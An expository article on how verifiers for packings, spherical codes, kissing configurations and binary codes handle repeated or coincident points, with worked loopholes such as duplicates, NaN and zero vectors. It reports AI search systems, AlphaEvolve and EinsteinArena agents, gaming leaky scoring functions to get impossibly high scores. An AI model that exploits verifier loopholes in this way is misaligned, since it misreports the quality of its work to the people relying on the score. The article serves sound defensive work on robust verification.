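# Minimum-separation and distinctness checks for point sets and codes

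## Packings, codes and the programs that check them

Many problems in geometry and coding theory involve finding a large collection of points that all lie some distance apart, or of strings of zeros and ones that differ in many places. A program can check a list submitted as an answer. Whoever writes the program has to decide how it handles a list that contains the same point twice, or two points so close together that they are effectively the same. Minimum-separation and distinctness checks are the rules for these cases. They make little difference for some problems, but for others a missing check lets a worthless list score as a record.

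### Points that keep apart

A sphere packing is an arrangement of equal balls that may touch but do not overlap. Balls of radius 1 do not overlap if and only if their centres are at least 2 apart, so packing them amounts to choosing points separated by at least that distance. In the plane the balls are discs. Discs of radius 1 centred on a square grid with spacing 2 cover π/4 of the plane, about 79 per cent. Sliding every other row along by half a step and pushing the rows together raises this to about 91 per cent, the highest possible. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, list the densest packing as an open problem in every dimension except 1, 2, 3, 8 and 24. There are also finite versions, such as fitting a given number of discs into a square.

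A spherical code is a finite set of points on a sphere, judged by the smallest distance (or angle) between two of them. The best-known case is the Tammes problem, where the goal is to place n points on an ordinary sphere so that this smallest distance is as large as possible. The best arrangement for four points is the corners of a regular tetrahedron, where every two points are about 1.633 apart on a sphere of radius 1. For twelve points it is the corners of a regular icosahedron, with a smallest distance of about 1.051. Mathematicians have proved the optimum for every n from 3 to 14 and for n = 24. For other n, most records are the best arrangements found by computer so far.

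In a kissing configuration, equal spheres touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. At most six coins fit around a seventh in the plane, and at most 12 spheres fit around another in three dimensions. If the spheres have radius 1, the outer centres are at distance 2 from the central one and at least 2 from each other. *Finding Kissing Numbers with Game-theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Tao and colleagues, 2025) uses an equivalent condition: the angle between any two outer centres, seen from the middle, has a cosine of at most 1/2, so it is at least 60 degrees. A kissing configuration is therefore a spherical code with a minimum angle of 60 degrees. The corners of an icosahedron satisfy this condition because neighbouring corners are about 63.4 degrees apart, which leaves twelve spheres placed there some room to move.

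The kissing number is proven only in dimensions 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 24, where it is 2, 6, 12, 24, 240 and 196,560 spheres respectively. In every other dimension, the largest known configuration is smaller than the best proven upper bound. In dimension 11, that bound is 868, and the record was 593 until AI agents raised it to 604 in 2026.

The goal in the Tammes problem is to maximize the minimum distance between a fixed number of points. In the kissing problem, it is to fit as many points as possible at a fixed minimum distance, so repeating a point can raise the score if the checker misses the duplicate.

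### Words that differ in many places

The same kind of problem arises for codes, with words in place of points. A binary word is a string of zeros and ones of a fixed length n. The Hamming distance between two words is the number of positions in which they differ, so 11100 and 11011 are at distance 3. A code is a set of such words, called codewords, and its minimum distance is the smallest Hamming distance between two different codewords.

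Any two of the four words 00000, 11100, 00111 and 11011 differ in at least three places, so the minimum distance of this code is 3. If a sender transmits one of them and noise flips a single bit, the received word is at distance 1 from the one sent and at least 2 from the other three, so the receiver can correct the error by choosing the nearest codeword. Engineers therefore want a large minimum distance, but they also want many codewords, because each codeword stands for one possible message. These aims conflict, and the standard measure of the tradeoff is A(n,d), the largest number of binary words of length n that pairwise differ in at least d places.

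The example shows that A(5,3) is at least 4. It is exactly 4 because five words cannot all differ from one another in at least three positions. Five words form ten pairs, so if they did, the distances would add up to at least 30. Each position adds at most 6 to that total, when the five symbols split three against two, so the five positions add at most 30. Every distance would then have to be exactly 3. But the three distances among any three words have an even sum, since each position where the words do not all agree adds exactly 2, and 3 + 3 + 3 is odd.

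For longer words, such neat arguments are usually unavailable, but we can still prove a lower bound on A(n,d) by constructing a large code and checking it with a program. Similarly, for kissing numbers, an explicit list of 604 vectors that meets the condition proves that 604 spheres fit.

### What a verifier receives and returns

A verifier is a program that takes a submitted construction and accepts it, rejects it or scores it. The simplest input is a list in a file. On EinsteinArena, a public platform where AI agents work on open mathematical problems, an agent submits a file in a fixed format, and the verifier, a short piece of Python code, reads it and returns a single number. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon et al., 2026) describes the platform and calls the verifier its central artifact. Anyone can download the code and run it locally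 before submitting.

Other verifiers receive a program that produces the list, as in AlphaEvolve, the system that Georgiev and colleagues tested on 67 problems. A language model writes variants of existing programs, an evaluator runs and scores each one, and the higher-scoring variants become the basis of the next round. For most of the construction problems, the evolved program was itself a search routine. It had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to look for a good construction, and was scored on the best one it found.

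There are several ways to encode validity in the number a checking program returns. For packing squares into a unit square to maximise the sum of their side lengths, Georgiev and colleagues returned minus infinity if any two squares overlapped or one stuck out, and the sum otherwise. For kissing numbers, they fixed the number of vectors in advance and returned a penalty summed over all pairs of spheres. Two spheres whose centres are 1.9 apart, when the minimum is 2, add 0.1 to the penalty, and a total of zero means the configuration is valid. A search can reduce this penalty gradually, which it could not do with a yes-or-no result.

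Suppose a verifier for the three-dimensional kissing problem scores a list of points by the number of entries. It checks that every entry lies at distance 2 from the origin, and that any two entries that are different points are at least 2 apart. This appears to match the mathematical definition. Ma and colleagues, for example, define a generalised kissing number by a condition on "any two distinct vectors", which is correct on paper because a set cannot contain the same vector twice.

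A list can contain the same point more than once, so a verifier that counts list entries can overstate the size of a set. For the kissing number in three dimensions, a list could contain the point (2, 0, 0) a million times. Every entry lies at the right distance from the origin, and none of the roughly 500 billion pairs consists of two different points, so a verifier that tests the distance only between different points never applies that test. It returns 1,000,000, although the true maximum is 12. A verifier for A(n,d) has the same flaw if it compares only different codewords, because it accepts a list that repeats one codeword any number of times.

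A score of a million in three dimensions would at least raise eyebrows. A single repeat is harder to spot. Take the valid configuration of 604 spheres in dimension 11 and list one of the vectors a second time. The faulty verifier returns 605, which is a new record, a plausible one, and comfortably below the proven limit of 868. Nobody would reject it on sight. (This is a loophole derived by reasoning. The penalty scores that Georgiev and colleagues and Bianchi and colleagues used for kissing numbers cover all pairs in the list, so a repeated vector costs the full 2 points there.)

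### Why automated search finds the gaps

Mathematicians know that padding a list with copies makes the result worthless, so the checking programs they write for their own use can be sloppy. An automated search is guided only by the score, and it makes a great many attempts. A single evolved routine in AlphaEvolve may try millions of candidate constructions within its time limit. A routine that extends a good configuration by adding vectors from a larger pool will sooner or later add a duplicate by accident, and if the verifier counts it, the score rises without any real improvement. Selection then favours that program and its descendants over programs whose valid configurations score lower.

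Bianchi and colleagues report that they often had to strengthen their verifiers after launch to keep out invalid solutions, numerical instabilities and overflow, and that agents optimise aggressively against the scoring function. The case they describe in detail, the kissing verifier, involved numerical precision, not repeated points.

Georgiev and colleagues say that the choice of verifier critically affects the quality of what the system discovers, and that the search is sometimes drawn towards stable, trivial solutions. They also report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited loopholes in a problem's set-up instead of solving it. Their main example is a leaky verifier, which accepts some invalid answers because it replaces a global constraint, such as positivity, with a discrete version. Suppose a function must be positive everywhere between 0 and 1, but the verifier checks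 only 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function cos(20πx) passes because it equals 1 at all eleven points, but it falls to −1 halfway between them and is negative over half of the interval.

Their paper describes two fuller cases of the same kind. In the first problem they tried, a question about how a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself, they let the system propose arbitrary functions and computed the integrals numerically. It always ended up with a highly irregular function whose integrals were computed wrongly, giving an impossibly high score. The other case concerns the smallest proportion of triangles that a graph with a given proportion of edges must contain. The system supplied 100 points on or above the unknown curve, the verifier joined them with straight lines, and a smaller area under the lines meant a better score. But the true curve bulges upwards in places, so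 a straight line between two valid points can pass below it. The system spaced its points to reduce the area as much as possible in this way. The researchers noticed because the area was smaller than the proven optimum, a check that isn't available for unsolved problems. They repaired the score by replacing the straight lines with bounds that also hold between the points.

None of these examples involves repeated points, so none is a recorded instance of the repeated-point loophole. They do show that a search of this kind will exploit a difference between the score and the problem where one exists, which is good reason to take the loophole seriously.

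The same paper comes close to the subject in two problems where points can crowd together. The first asks whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at equal distance from it. Georgiev and colleagues searched for a counterexample by scoring how far the distances were from being equal and dividing by the square of the shortest side. They say the division prevented "naive attempts to cheat" by moving points very close together or very far apart, but it is unclear whether the system had made such attempts or the researchers foresaw them. The second problem asks for many points in the plane, no three on a line, without a convex polygon of a given size among them. To avoid floating-point trouble, the verifier returned minus infinity whenever two points were too close or three formed too small a triangle. A rule against identical points would have prevented little in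 either case, since moving a copy by a billionth of a unit makes it a different point.

A stricter rule that requires a minimum distance between points may reject a correct answer to the second problem, which allows two points to lie very close together. Whoever writes a verifier therefore has to decide whether it is enough for all the points or codewords to be distinct, or whether every two must also be some minimum distance apart. If the rule does require a minimum distance, they also have to decide how large it should be, given the number of points, the dimension, the scale of the coordinates and the precision of the arithmetic.

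## Lists, sets and multisets

Agrell's *Database of sphere packings* defines a packing as a set of points in which the distance between "any pair of points" is at least a given value. That wording is clear for a set, but it has two possible meanings for a list with repeated entries.

Let x₁, x₂, …, x_N be the list and let r > 0 be the required distance. The position reading requires xᵢ and xⱼ to be at least r apart whenever i ≠ j, while the value reading requires this only when xᵢ ≠ xⱼ. If entries 3 and 8 are the same point, the list fails under the position reading, because the two entries have different positions but are at distance zero. The value reading places no condition on this pair, because the entries are equal.

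A list satisfies the position reading exactly when it satisfies the value reading and exact distinctness, meaning that no two entries are the same point. The two readings therefore agree for lists without repeats.

A programmer can easily implement the value reading by accident. A loop over every x and every y in the list compares each entry with itself, which always gives a distance of zero, so the program has to skip those comparisons. The test `if x != y` skips them, but it also skips comparisons between equal entries at different positions. The test `if i != j`, where i and j are positions, skips only the comparison of an entry with itself.

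### Four verifiers on one list

The code 00000, 11100, 00111, 11011, used earlier, is as large as a code of length 5 with minimum distance 3 can be. A list that contains each of its words 1,000 times has 4,000 entries and 7,998,000 pairs of positions. The two entries are the same word in 1,998,000 of those pairs and different words, at distance 3 or 4, in the other 6,000,000. Four verifiers that all require a distance of at least 3 treat this list as follows.

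| Verifier | Pairs it measures | Smallest distance found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests all pairs of positions | 7,998,000 | 0 | Rejected |
| Tests only unequal pairs, counts the list | 6,000,000 | 3 | Accepted, 4,000 words |
| Removes duplicates, then counts and measures | 6 | 3 | Accepted, 4 words |
| Rejects any duplicate | none | none | Rejected |

Only the verifier that skips equal pairs but still counts every entry in the list gives a false answer. There are only 32 binary words of length 5, so a code of that length can't have 4,000 distinct words, whatever its minimum distance. The error comes from measuring distance on the set of distinct words but taking the size from the list. Using either the set or the list for both would avoid it.

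### How Lean states separation

Mathematicians who write proofs for a computer have to choose explicitly between the value reading and the position reading. Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and Mathlib is its main library of mathematics. LeanSearch's *Mathlib.Logic.Pairwise* gives the library's basic notion as a relation that holds between i and j for all i ≠ j. A distance condition of this form is the value reading if i and j are elements of a set, and the position reading if they are positions in a list.

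Mathlib uses the value reading and defines the separation of a set, named `infsep`, as the greatest lower bound of the distances between distinct points in the set. Robson (2022) needed the minimum distance of a set for work on coding theory and started a discussion among Lean users, *Opposite of diameter of an (e)metric space*, to find a name for the quantity. The definition grew out of that discussion.

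In that discussion Sebastien Gouezel pointed out that the union of two well-separated sets can have a small separation. The sets {0, 1} and {ε, 1 + ε} each have separation 1, but for small ε > 0 their union has separation ε. On the value reading, the separation of the union falls towards zero as ε shrinks, then jumps back to 1 at ε = 0, because the two sets coincide and their union is {0, 1}. On the position reading, the list 0, 1, ε, 1 + ε still has separation ε for small ε > 0, but its separation at ε = 0 is zero. A search that pushes points together under the value reading therefore gets worse and worse scores until the points coincide exactly and the penalty vanishes.

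Mathlib can express either reading for a list, which in Lean is a function f from positions to points. One of its lemmas is about the set of values f takes, which has separation at least d exactly when f(x) and f(y) are at least d apart whenever f(x) ≠ f(y), so applying the library's separation to a list's values gives the value reading. Another theorem, which LeanSearch lists, assumes that f(x) and f(y) are at least ε apart for any two distinct positions x and y. This is the position reading, and it prevents f from repeating a value. Anyone who formalises a verifier for lists has to choose between the two readings.

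The best-known recent use of such a definition is the formal proof that the E₈ lattice gives the densest sphere packing in dimension 8. Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026) describe the project in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8*. The proof was completed in February 2026, after an AI model called Gauss supplied the final stages. People had already written the definitions, which represent a packing by a set of centres and a number called the separation, together with proofs that this number is positive and that any two distinct centres are at least that far apart.

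The paper's prose requires a distance of at least r "for all" x and y in the set, without the word "distinct". Taken literally, this includes x = y, where the distance is zero, so only the empty set would qualify. The Lean code is correct because it uses the pairwise relation, which covers only x ≠ y. The project's online blueprint, *Sphere Packing in R^8*, and its code documentation, *SpherePacking.Basic.SpherePacking*, both include "distinct" in the definition. The code, blueprint and documentation all distinguish points by value, which is harmless here because a set has no repeated elements.

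The definition of density used by Hariharan and colleagues gives further protection against duplicates, because it relies on the volume of the union of the balls, which a second copy of a ball does not change. A program for finite packings might instead multiply the number of centres by the volume of one ball. The two calculations agree for a valid packing, since the balls do not overlap, but if a list repeats every centre once, the multiplication gives twice the true volume. A verifier that combines this shortcut with the value reading has the same fault as the one that counted 4,000 codewords.

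### Removing duplicates or rejecting the submission

Removing duplicates and rejecting the whole submission both prevent the false count. The better choice depends on whether the problem maximises, minimises or fixes the number of points.

When the goal is to maximize the number of points, removing duplicates gives the correct score. If somebody submits the 604-sphere kissing configuration with one vector listed twice, a verifier that removes duplicates returns 604, while one that rejects them discards a valid configuration over a clerical error. Removal is therefore more useful in an automated search, where accidental repeats are likely. The case for rejection is stronger when a submission claims a record, because a duplicate means that the submitter's count is wrong and the construction should be rechecked.

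Removing repeats is only as reliable as the program's test for equality, which can miss a repeat if the same point is written in two different ways. Testing all pairs of positions in the shortened list afterwards is safer, because any remaining repeat will give a distance of zero, or very nearly zero if the coordinates are rounded.

The goal in some problems is to use as few elements as possible. A difference basis is a set of integers whose differences include every whole number from 1 up to some v. For example, the set {0, 1, 4, 6} has differences 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, so v = 6. EinsteinArena's version of the problem is to minimise the square of the number of elements, divided by v. This set scores 16/6, or about 2.667, which is close to the best score that Bianchi and colleagues list, about 2.639.

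Their verifier accepts a list of at most 2,000 non-negative integers, converts it to a set, and adds 0 if it is missing before computing the score. The list 0, 1, 1, 4, 6, 6 becomes {0, 1, 4, 6} and scores 2.667. Counting the repeats would have given a worse score, 36/6 = 6. Repeats don't help under either rule, and removing them spares an honest submission a needless penalty. *Cardinalities of g-difference sets* (2025), which studies a more general version of the problem, also defines a difference basis as a set of integers.

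Unlike removing duplicates, automatically adding 0 can worsen the score of a correct answer. Shifting every element by 5 leaves all the differences unchanged, so {5, 6, 9, 11} is as good a basis as {0, 1, 4, 6}. But the verifier turns it into {0, 5, 6, 9, 11}, which has five elements and still reaches only v = 6, for a score of about 4.17. A submitter can avoid this by shifting the set to start at 0, but any change that a verifier makes to a submission before scoring it should preserve the value of a correct answer.

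The opposite mixture of list and set would be dangerous in a minimisation problem. Suppose each difference from 1 to 6 had to occur at least twice. Listing 0, 1, 4, 6 twice over produces each difference four times if the program compares positions. If it then removes duplicates before counting the elements, it reports a valid basis with four elements. That is impossible, because four integers form only six pairs and the condition needs at least twelve. In this case the list supplies the condition and the set supplies the size, the reverse of the error with the 4,000 codewords. (Both are loopholes derived by reasoning, and EinsteinArena's verifier has neither.)

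When a problem fixes the number of points, removing duplicates can create a loophole. EinsteinArena has a Tammes problem with 50 points on a sphere of radius 1, where the record minimum distance is about 0.5135. A list could contain the north pole 25 times and the south pole 25 times. Removing duplicates would leave two points at distance 2, the largest possible on that sphere. A verifier that then measured the distance without recounting the points would report a score almost four times the record. A verifier that recounted would find two points instead of 50 and reject the list, so it could simply have rejected duplicates from the start. The actual verifier takes the minimum distance over all pairs of positions in the list, so this submission scores zero.

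In EinsteinArena's version of the problem about triangles in graphs, the verifier sorts the submitted points, removes duplicates and adds up the areas between neighbouring points. Removing duplicates does not change the score, because a repeated point would only add a strip of zero width.

### Lists with no pairs

If the list in the Tammes example had consisted of 50 copies of the north pole, removing duplicates would have left one point and no pairs to measure. The verifier would then have to take the minimum of an empty collection of distances. By the usual mathematical convention, this minimum is infinite, because adding a number to a collection can never raise its minimum. The list would therefore score higher than any arrangement of 50 distinct points.

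Mathlib has a version of separation for each convention. `einfsep` allows infinite values and is infinite for the empty set and for a single point. `infsep` must return a real number, and it returns 0 in both cases. For a finite set, a result of 0 from `infsep` therefore means that the set has at most one point, not that two points coincide.

The separation of a single point should be infinity when the verifier compares it with a fixed threshold, because there is no second point that could be too close. For example, two words of length 5 cannot differ in six places, so the largest code with minimum distance 6 has exactly one word. A verifier that assigns this code a separation of 0 rejects the correct answer. But if the separation is itself the score, 0 is the safe choice, because infinity would give a single point an unbeatable score. The simplest solution is to check the number of points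 first, so that the verifier never computes a minimum over no pairs.

Python's built-in `min` function raises an error on an empty collection unless the programmer supplies a default. A default of infinity prevents the crash but may be harder to notice than an error.

Infinity can also be a safe value when lower scores are better. EinsteinArena's difference-bases verifier turns an empty list into {0}, finds no positive differences and returns infinity, the worst possible score. Problems that maximise the number of points leave little to exploit, because an empty list correctly scores 0 and a single point correctly scores 1.

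### Where repeats are legitimate

Repeated entries have added nothing in the problems so far, but in other problems the number of times an element occurs is part of the answer. Such an answer is a multiset, a collection in which every occurrence counts. A verifier that removes duplicates from a multiset will corrupt correct answers.

A block design is a collection of equal-sized subsets, called blocks, of a set of points, such that every two points lie together in the same number of blocks. The Fano plane, a standard example, has seven points and seven blocks of three points each, and every two points share exactly one block. Listing each block twice gives 14 blocks, and every two points then share exactly two. This is a valid design because the usual definition allows repeated blocks, but a verifier that removes duplicates is left with only seven blocks and rejects it. Mathematicians call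 a design without repeated blocks simple. If a problem requires a simple design, its statement must include that condition. A simple design with the same parameters as the doubled Fano plane does exist, because two Fano planes on the same seven points can have no block in common.

In coding theory, a generator matrix can legitimately have repeated columns. The matrix is a compact description of a linear code, whose codewords are all the sums of the matrix's rows, with 1 + 1 = 0. The rows 101 and 011 generate the words 000, 101, 011 and 110, any two of which differ in two places. Repeating every column doubles the length to 6 and the minimum distance to 4, and leaves four different codewords. This code is optimal, because no code of length 6 with minimum distance 4 has more than four words. A two-row matrix must repeat columns to achieve this, because there are only three different nonzero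 columns of height 2 and a column of zeros adds nothing to any distance. Repeated rows, however, make different messages produce the same codeword.

Spherical designs are less clear-cut. A spherical t-design is a collection of points on a sphere where every polynomial of degree at most t has the same average over the points as over the whole sphere. The six corners of a regular octahedron, (±1, 0, 0), (0, ±1, 0) and (0, 0, ±1), form a 3-design. For example, x² is 1 at two of the corners and 0 at the other four, so its average is 1/3, the same as over the sphere. The property fails at degree 4, because the average of x⁴ is still 1/3 over the corners but 1/5 over the sphere.

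Listing every corner of an octahedron twice doubles both the number of points and the sum of any function over them, so every average stays the same. If repeated points are allowed, the octahedron gives 3-designs of size 12, 18, 24 and so on, and a problem that asks for a 3-design with 12 points becomes trivial. Some definitions of a design allow repeated points, while others require a set.

Requiring distinct points does not make those sizes any harder to achieve. Rotating a spherical design gives another spherical design, so we can combine the octahedron with a slightly rotated copy. If the rotation is small enough and moves every corner, the twelve points are all different and every average is still exact. The rotation can be as small as we like, so the new points can lie arbitrarily close to the old ones. Excluding such combinations requires a condition on the distance between points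 or on how the design may be built.

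## Problems whose own condition already excludes repeated points

In many problems a single repeated point ruins the score, whereas a spherical design is still a design after every point is doubled. In the Tammes problem, for example, the score is the smallest distance between points, so a repeated point makes it zero. A verifier for such a problem needs no separate rule about duplicates, provided it compares all pairs of positions in the list. The table groups some common problems by the effect of a repeated point.

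| Problem | Effect of a repeat | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tammes: maximise the smallest distance on a sphere | Score of 0, the worst possible | Two copies are at distance 0 |
| Thomson: minimise the sum of 1/distance on a sphere | Infinite energy | The two copies contribute 1/0 |
| Minimise the largest distance divided by the smallest | Infinite ratio | The smallest distance is 0 |
| Heilbronn: maximise the smallest triangle formed by three of the points | Score of 0 | Two copies and any third point form a triangle of area 0 |
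| Pack circles of positive radius | Invalid | The centres must be at least the sum of the two radii apart |
| Kissing problem with a fixed number of spheres and an overlap penalty | Penalty of 2 | Two copies overlap completely |
| Maximise the volume of a polyhedron with n corners on a sphere | No gain | A second copy of a corner adds no volume |
| Minimise the number of distinct distances | Better score | A copy has the same distances to the other points as the original |
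| Maximise incidences between points and lines | Better score | Every line through the point counts again |
| Maximise a set with no forbidden triple, skipping triples with equal points | Better score | The count rises and the copy creates no new triple to test |

The Thomson problem comes from physics, where the points are electrons that repel each other. The Heilbronn problem is usually set in a fixed region, and EinsteinArena's version has 11 points in an equilateral triangle.

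In the first four problems, configurations with nearly coincident points also score badly. In the Heilbronn problem, suppose two points in a triangle of side 1 are a distance d apart. Any third point is at most 1 away from the line through them, so the three form a triangle of area at most d/2. The best score that Bianchi and colleagues list is about 0.0365 of the whole triangle's area, or about 0.0158. Any configuration that matches it must therefore have all its points at least 0.0316 apart, so a separation rule with a smaller threshold would not exclude any such configuration.

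In circle packing, the non-overlap condition excludes repeated centres only if the radii must be positive. EinsteinArena requires positive radii, but the model in *Global Optimization for Combinatorial Geometry Problems Revisited in the Era of LLMs* (Berthold, Kamp and colleagues, 2026) allows a radius of zero, as does the circle-packing task in *Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery* (Leleu, Gunathilaka and colleagues, 2026). Two circles of radius zero can share a centre, because their centres need only be 0 + 0 apart. This is harmless in both papers, where the score is the sum of the radii and such circles add nothing. If the score were the number of circles, one could raise it without limit by placing circles of radius zero at one point.

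### Problems that reward repeats

An incidence is a pair consisting of a point and a line through it. Three distinct points and three distinct lines have at most six incidences, which the corners and sides of a triangle achieve. If the list contains one point three times and all three lines pass through it, a program that counts pairs of list entries counts nine incidences. In general, n copies of a point on m lines are counted as nm incidences, whereas the maximum for n distinct points and m distinct lines is n^(2/3)m^(2/3) + n + m, up to a constant factor.

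Georgiev and colleagues restricted their incidence experiments to points with integer coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts, because floating-point arithmetic cannot establish whether a point lies exactly on a line. This restriction does not exclude repeats, so the problem needs a separate distinctness rule. Minimising the number of distinct distances also needs one, because a list of 100 entries that repeats the corners of an equilateral triangle has only one nonzero distance. So does counting pairs at distance exactly 1.

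A condition that forbids certain triples may or may not exclude repeated points, depending on how the program tests it. One of the problems Georgiev and colleagues tried asks for the largest subset of an n × n grid with no isosceles triangle, where three equally spaced points on a line also count as one. If the program tests every three entries in the list, a repeated point fails because any third point is equally far from both copies. If it skips triples that contain equal points, each copy adds one to the count without violating the condition. For the 64 × 64 grid, researchers who had found a set of 110 points guessed that 112 was possible, but months of attempts failed to produce such a set. The faulty test would have counted 112 points if two of their 110 were listed twice.

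Testing every combination of positions does not always exclude repeated points. In the problem about avoiding convex polygons, AlphaEvolve found 32 points with no convex heptagon, but its best set of 33 points contained one. Listing one of the 32 points twice gives 33 entries and still no convex heptagon, since two corners of a heptagon cannot coincide. A program that only counted heptagons would report this as an improvement on the best known lower bound. The problem's other condition, that no three points lie on a line, excludes the repeat because two copies of a point and any third point always lie on a line. Georgiev and colleagues' verifier rules it out through its limits on small triangles and close points.

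### Dropping the zero distances

A programmer can accidentally remove a problem's built-in protection against repeated points. One example is the max/min distance ratio problem for 16 points in the plane, where the best known squared ratio is about 12.889. A convenient way to find the smallest distance is to compute the full 16 × 16 distance table and take its smallest entry, ignoring the diagonal zeros that come from comparing each point with itself. In Python, with the table stored in an array `D`, the expression `D[D > 0].min()` does this, but it also ignores any zeros that come from repeated points.

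If the 16 points are stacked on the corners of an equilateral triangle with side 1, six on one corner and five on each of the others, then 35 of the 120 pairs are at distance 0 and 85 are at distance 1. The program discards the zeros, so the largest and smallest remaining distances are both 1, and it returns a ratio of 1, the lowest possible. Sixteen distinct points in the plane cannot achieve this ratio, because at most three can all be the same distance apart.

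Cheats that repeat fewer points are harder to notice. The lowest possible ratio of largest to smallest distance is 2 for seven points and about 2.247 for eight. A regular hexagon with its centre achieves 2, so if zero distances are ignored, listing the centre twice gives eight entries with a ratio below the proven optimum for eight points. For 16 points, there is no proven optimum to compare against. Removing a point never increases the ratio, so a program that ignores zero distances in effect lets a submitter use any number of distinct points up to 16.

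The solution is to exclude the diagonal by position, either by comparing only pairs with i < j or by setting the diagonal entries to infinity before taking the minimum. EinsteinArena's definition uses i < j.

Berthold and colleagues avoid the division. Scaling a configuration does not change its ratio, so they can fix the smallest squared distance at 1 and minimise the largest. Every pair must then have squared distance at least 1, so no point can repeat. Their second version fixes the largest squared distance at 1 and maximises the smallest. It allows repeated points, but they give the worst possible value, zero. Both versions have the same best configurations, and neither requires the program to handle an infinite score.

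The same mistake is at least as damaging in other problems. The best known energy for the Thomson problem with 282 points is about 37,147, but a program that skips zero distances gives 282 copies of the north pole an energy of 0. In the Heilbronn problem, a programmer might skip triangles of area zero as "degenerate". Eleven points stacked on the three corners of the region would then score 1, against a record of about 0.0365, because every remaining triangle is the whole region.

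The Thomson problem also shows how someone might make this mistake. Bianchi and colleagues define the energy as a sum over i < j, but their printed formula for EinsteinArena's score sums over i ≤ j. That includes the zero distance from each point to itself, so every submission would have infinite energy. This is presumably a misprint, since the platform reports finite scores. But a programmer who implemented the formula as printed might be tempted to fix the infinite energies by skipping zero distances.

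### Normalisation, zero vectors and undefined values

Many verifiers alter the submitted points before scoring them. For the kissing problem, EinsteinArena rescales each vector to length 2. The vectors (1, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 0) are different as submitted, but both become (2, 0, 0). A distinctness check on the original list would miss this duplicate, but the distance computed after rescaling is zero.

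Moving points back into a region can also merge them. Leleu and colleagues' verifier for the Heilbronn problem moves any point outside the triangle to the nearest point on its boundary. If the triangle has corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1/2, √3/2), the points (−1, −1) and (−2, −1) both move to the corner at the origin. The verifier computes the areas of the triangles formed by the points after moving them, so the merged points correctly give a score of 0.

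Normalisation also has a problem with the zero vector, which has no direction. Dividing it by its length gives 0/0, for which NumPy, the usual Python library for numerical arrays, returns NaN ("not a number") and a warning. Any distance calculated from NaN is also NaN, and every "less than" or "greater than" comparison with NaN is false.

A verifier that rejects a submission if some distance is below 2 therefore never rejects a zero vector. If it scores by the number of entries, somebody could raise their score by adding any number of zero vectors to the 604 valid vectors in dimension 11. Writing the test as `if not d >= 2: reject` prevents this, because it is equivalent to `if d < 2: reject` for ordinary numbers but also rejects NaN.

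The penalty formula has a similar problem. Python's built-in `max` keeps its first argument unless a later one is larger, so `max(0, 2 - d)` returns 0 when d is NaN, while `max(2 - d, 0)` returns NaN. With the first order, a list of 594 zero vectors would have a total penalty of 0, which is a perfect score. The built-in `min` also depends on order. In the Tammes problem with 50 points, if a list has the north and south poles followed by 48 zero vectors, the first distance is 2 and the rest are NaN, so `min` returns 2, far above the record.

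(These are loopholes derived by reasoning, and they depend on the software. Ordinary Python division by zero stops the program with an error. So, by default, does Python's decimal module, which EinsteinArena uses for the kissing problem.)

A submission can also contain NaN from the start, since Python's standard JSON reader accepts it as a number. Leleu and colleagues' Heilbronn verifier gives a score of 0 to any submission that has the wrong shape or contains a non-finite value. This check is enough for a problem without normalisation, but it would not catch a zero vector, whose coordinates are all finite. A verifier that normalises should therefore reject zero vectors beforehand or check for finite values again afterwards.

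A common way to avoid dividing by zero creates a different loophole. Suppose the program divides each vector by its length or by 10⁻¹², whichever is larger. A zero vector then stays at the origin, exactly 2 away from every correctly placed centre. Adding one to a valid configuration of 593 spheres would give 594 entries and no penalty, even though the added sphere coincides with the central one.

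The angle version of the kissing condition is even more vulnerable. For vectors of length 1, it requires the inner product of any two to be at most 1/2. A repeated vector fails because its inner product with its copy is 1. But the zero vector has inner product 0 with every vector, including another zero vector, so any number of zero vectors pass. The verifier therefore needs to check that every vector has length 1 as well as testing the pairs.

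### What a repeat costs under an overlap penalty

When the number of spheres is fixed, EinsteinArena's score for the kissing problem is the sum of max(0, 2 − distance) over all pairs. Adding a copy of one sphere to a valid configuration of 593 creates 593 new pairs. In 592 of them, the copy is at least 2 away from the other sphere, just as the original was, so these pairs add nothing. The remaining pair is the copy and its original, which are at distance 0 and add 2, so the total penalty is exactly 2.

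A repeat therefore scores badly, but its penalty is finite. Early in the search for 594 spheres, EinsteinArena's agents spent a long time on configurations with a penalty of about 0.156, roughly a thirteenth of the penalty for a repeat. Many small overlaps together carried a much smaller penalty than one complete overlap, so the agents had no reason to submit a duplicate.

The difference can be much smaller. Only six coins fit around a seventh in the plane, so seven outer coins must overlap. If the coins have radius 1, repeating one of six non-overlapping outer coins gives a penalty of 2. Moving the copy halfway around the ring towards the next coin reduces the penalty to about 1.93. The best arrangement spaces all seven evenly and has a penalty of about 1.85. The repeat is only 8 per cent worse than this optimum, but a search that makes small improvements will still move away from it.

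The penalty for further repeats depends on which spheres are copied. Copying eleven different spheres once each would extend the list from 593 entries to 604 and add a penalty of 22. Copying the same sphere eleven times would add a penalty of 132, because the twelve coincident spheres form 66 pairs.

This protection fails if the verifier makes the penalty too small. A list of 594 spheres has 176,121 pairs, so a total penalty of 2 averages about 0.000011 per pair, and a verifier that accepted any average below 0.0001 would accept the repeat. Repeats can also raise the score if it is the number of spheres minus some multiple of the penalty. Each copy of a different sphere adds 1 to the count and 2 to the penalty, so the score rises whenever the multiple is less than 1/2.

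Georgiev and colleagues used a squared penalty to look for cylinders of radius 1 that all touch each other, so the axes of any two must be exactly 2 apart. Each pair adds to the loss the square of the difference between 2 and the distance between its axes. AlphaEvolve found seven such cylinders to within numerical error, but could not reduce the loss for eight below 0.003. Repeating one of the seven would add 4 to the loss, counting each pair once.

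In their packing problems, the goal is to fit n copies of a shape into the smallest possible enlargement of that shape. The score is the scale of the enlargement plus a penalty equal to the area of any overlaps. For regular hexagons with side 1, the best scales they found were 3.931 for 11 hexagons and 3.942 for 12. Placing a twelfth hexagon exactly on top of one in the packing of 11 would avoid the 0.011 increase in scale, but it would add a whole hexagon's area, about 2.6, to the penalty.

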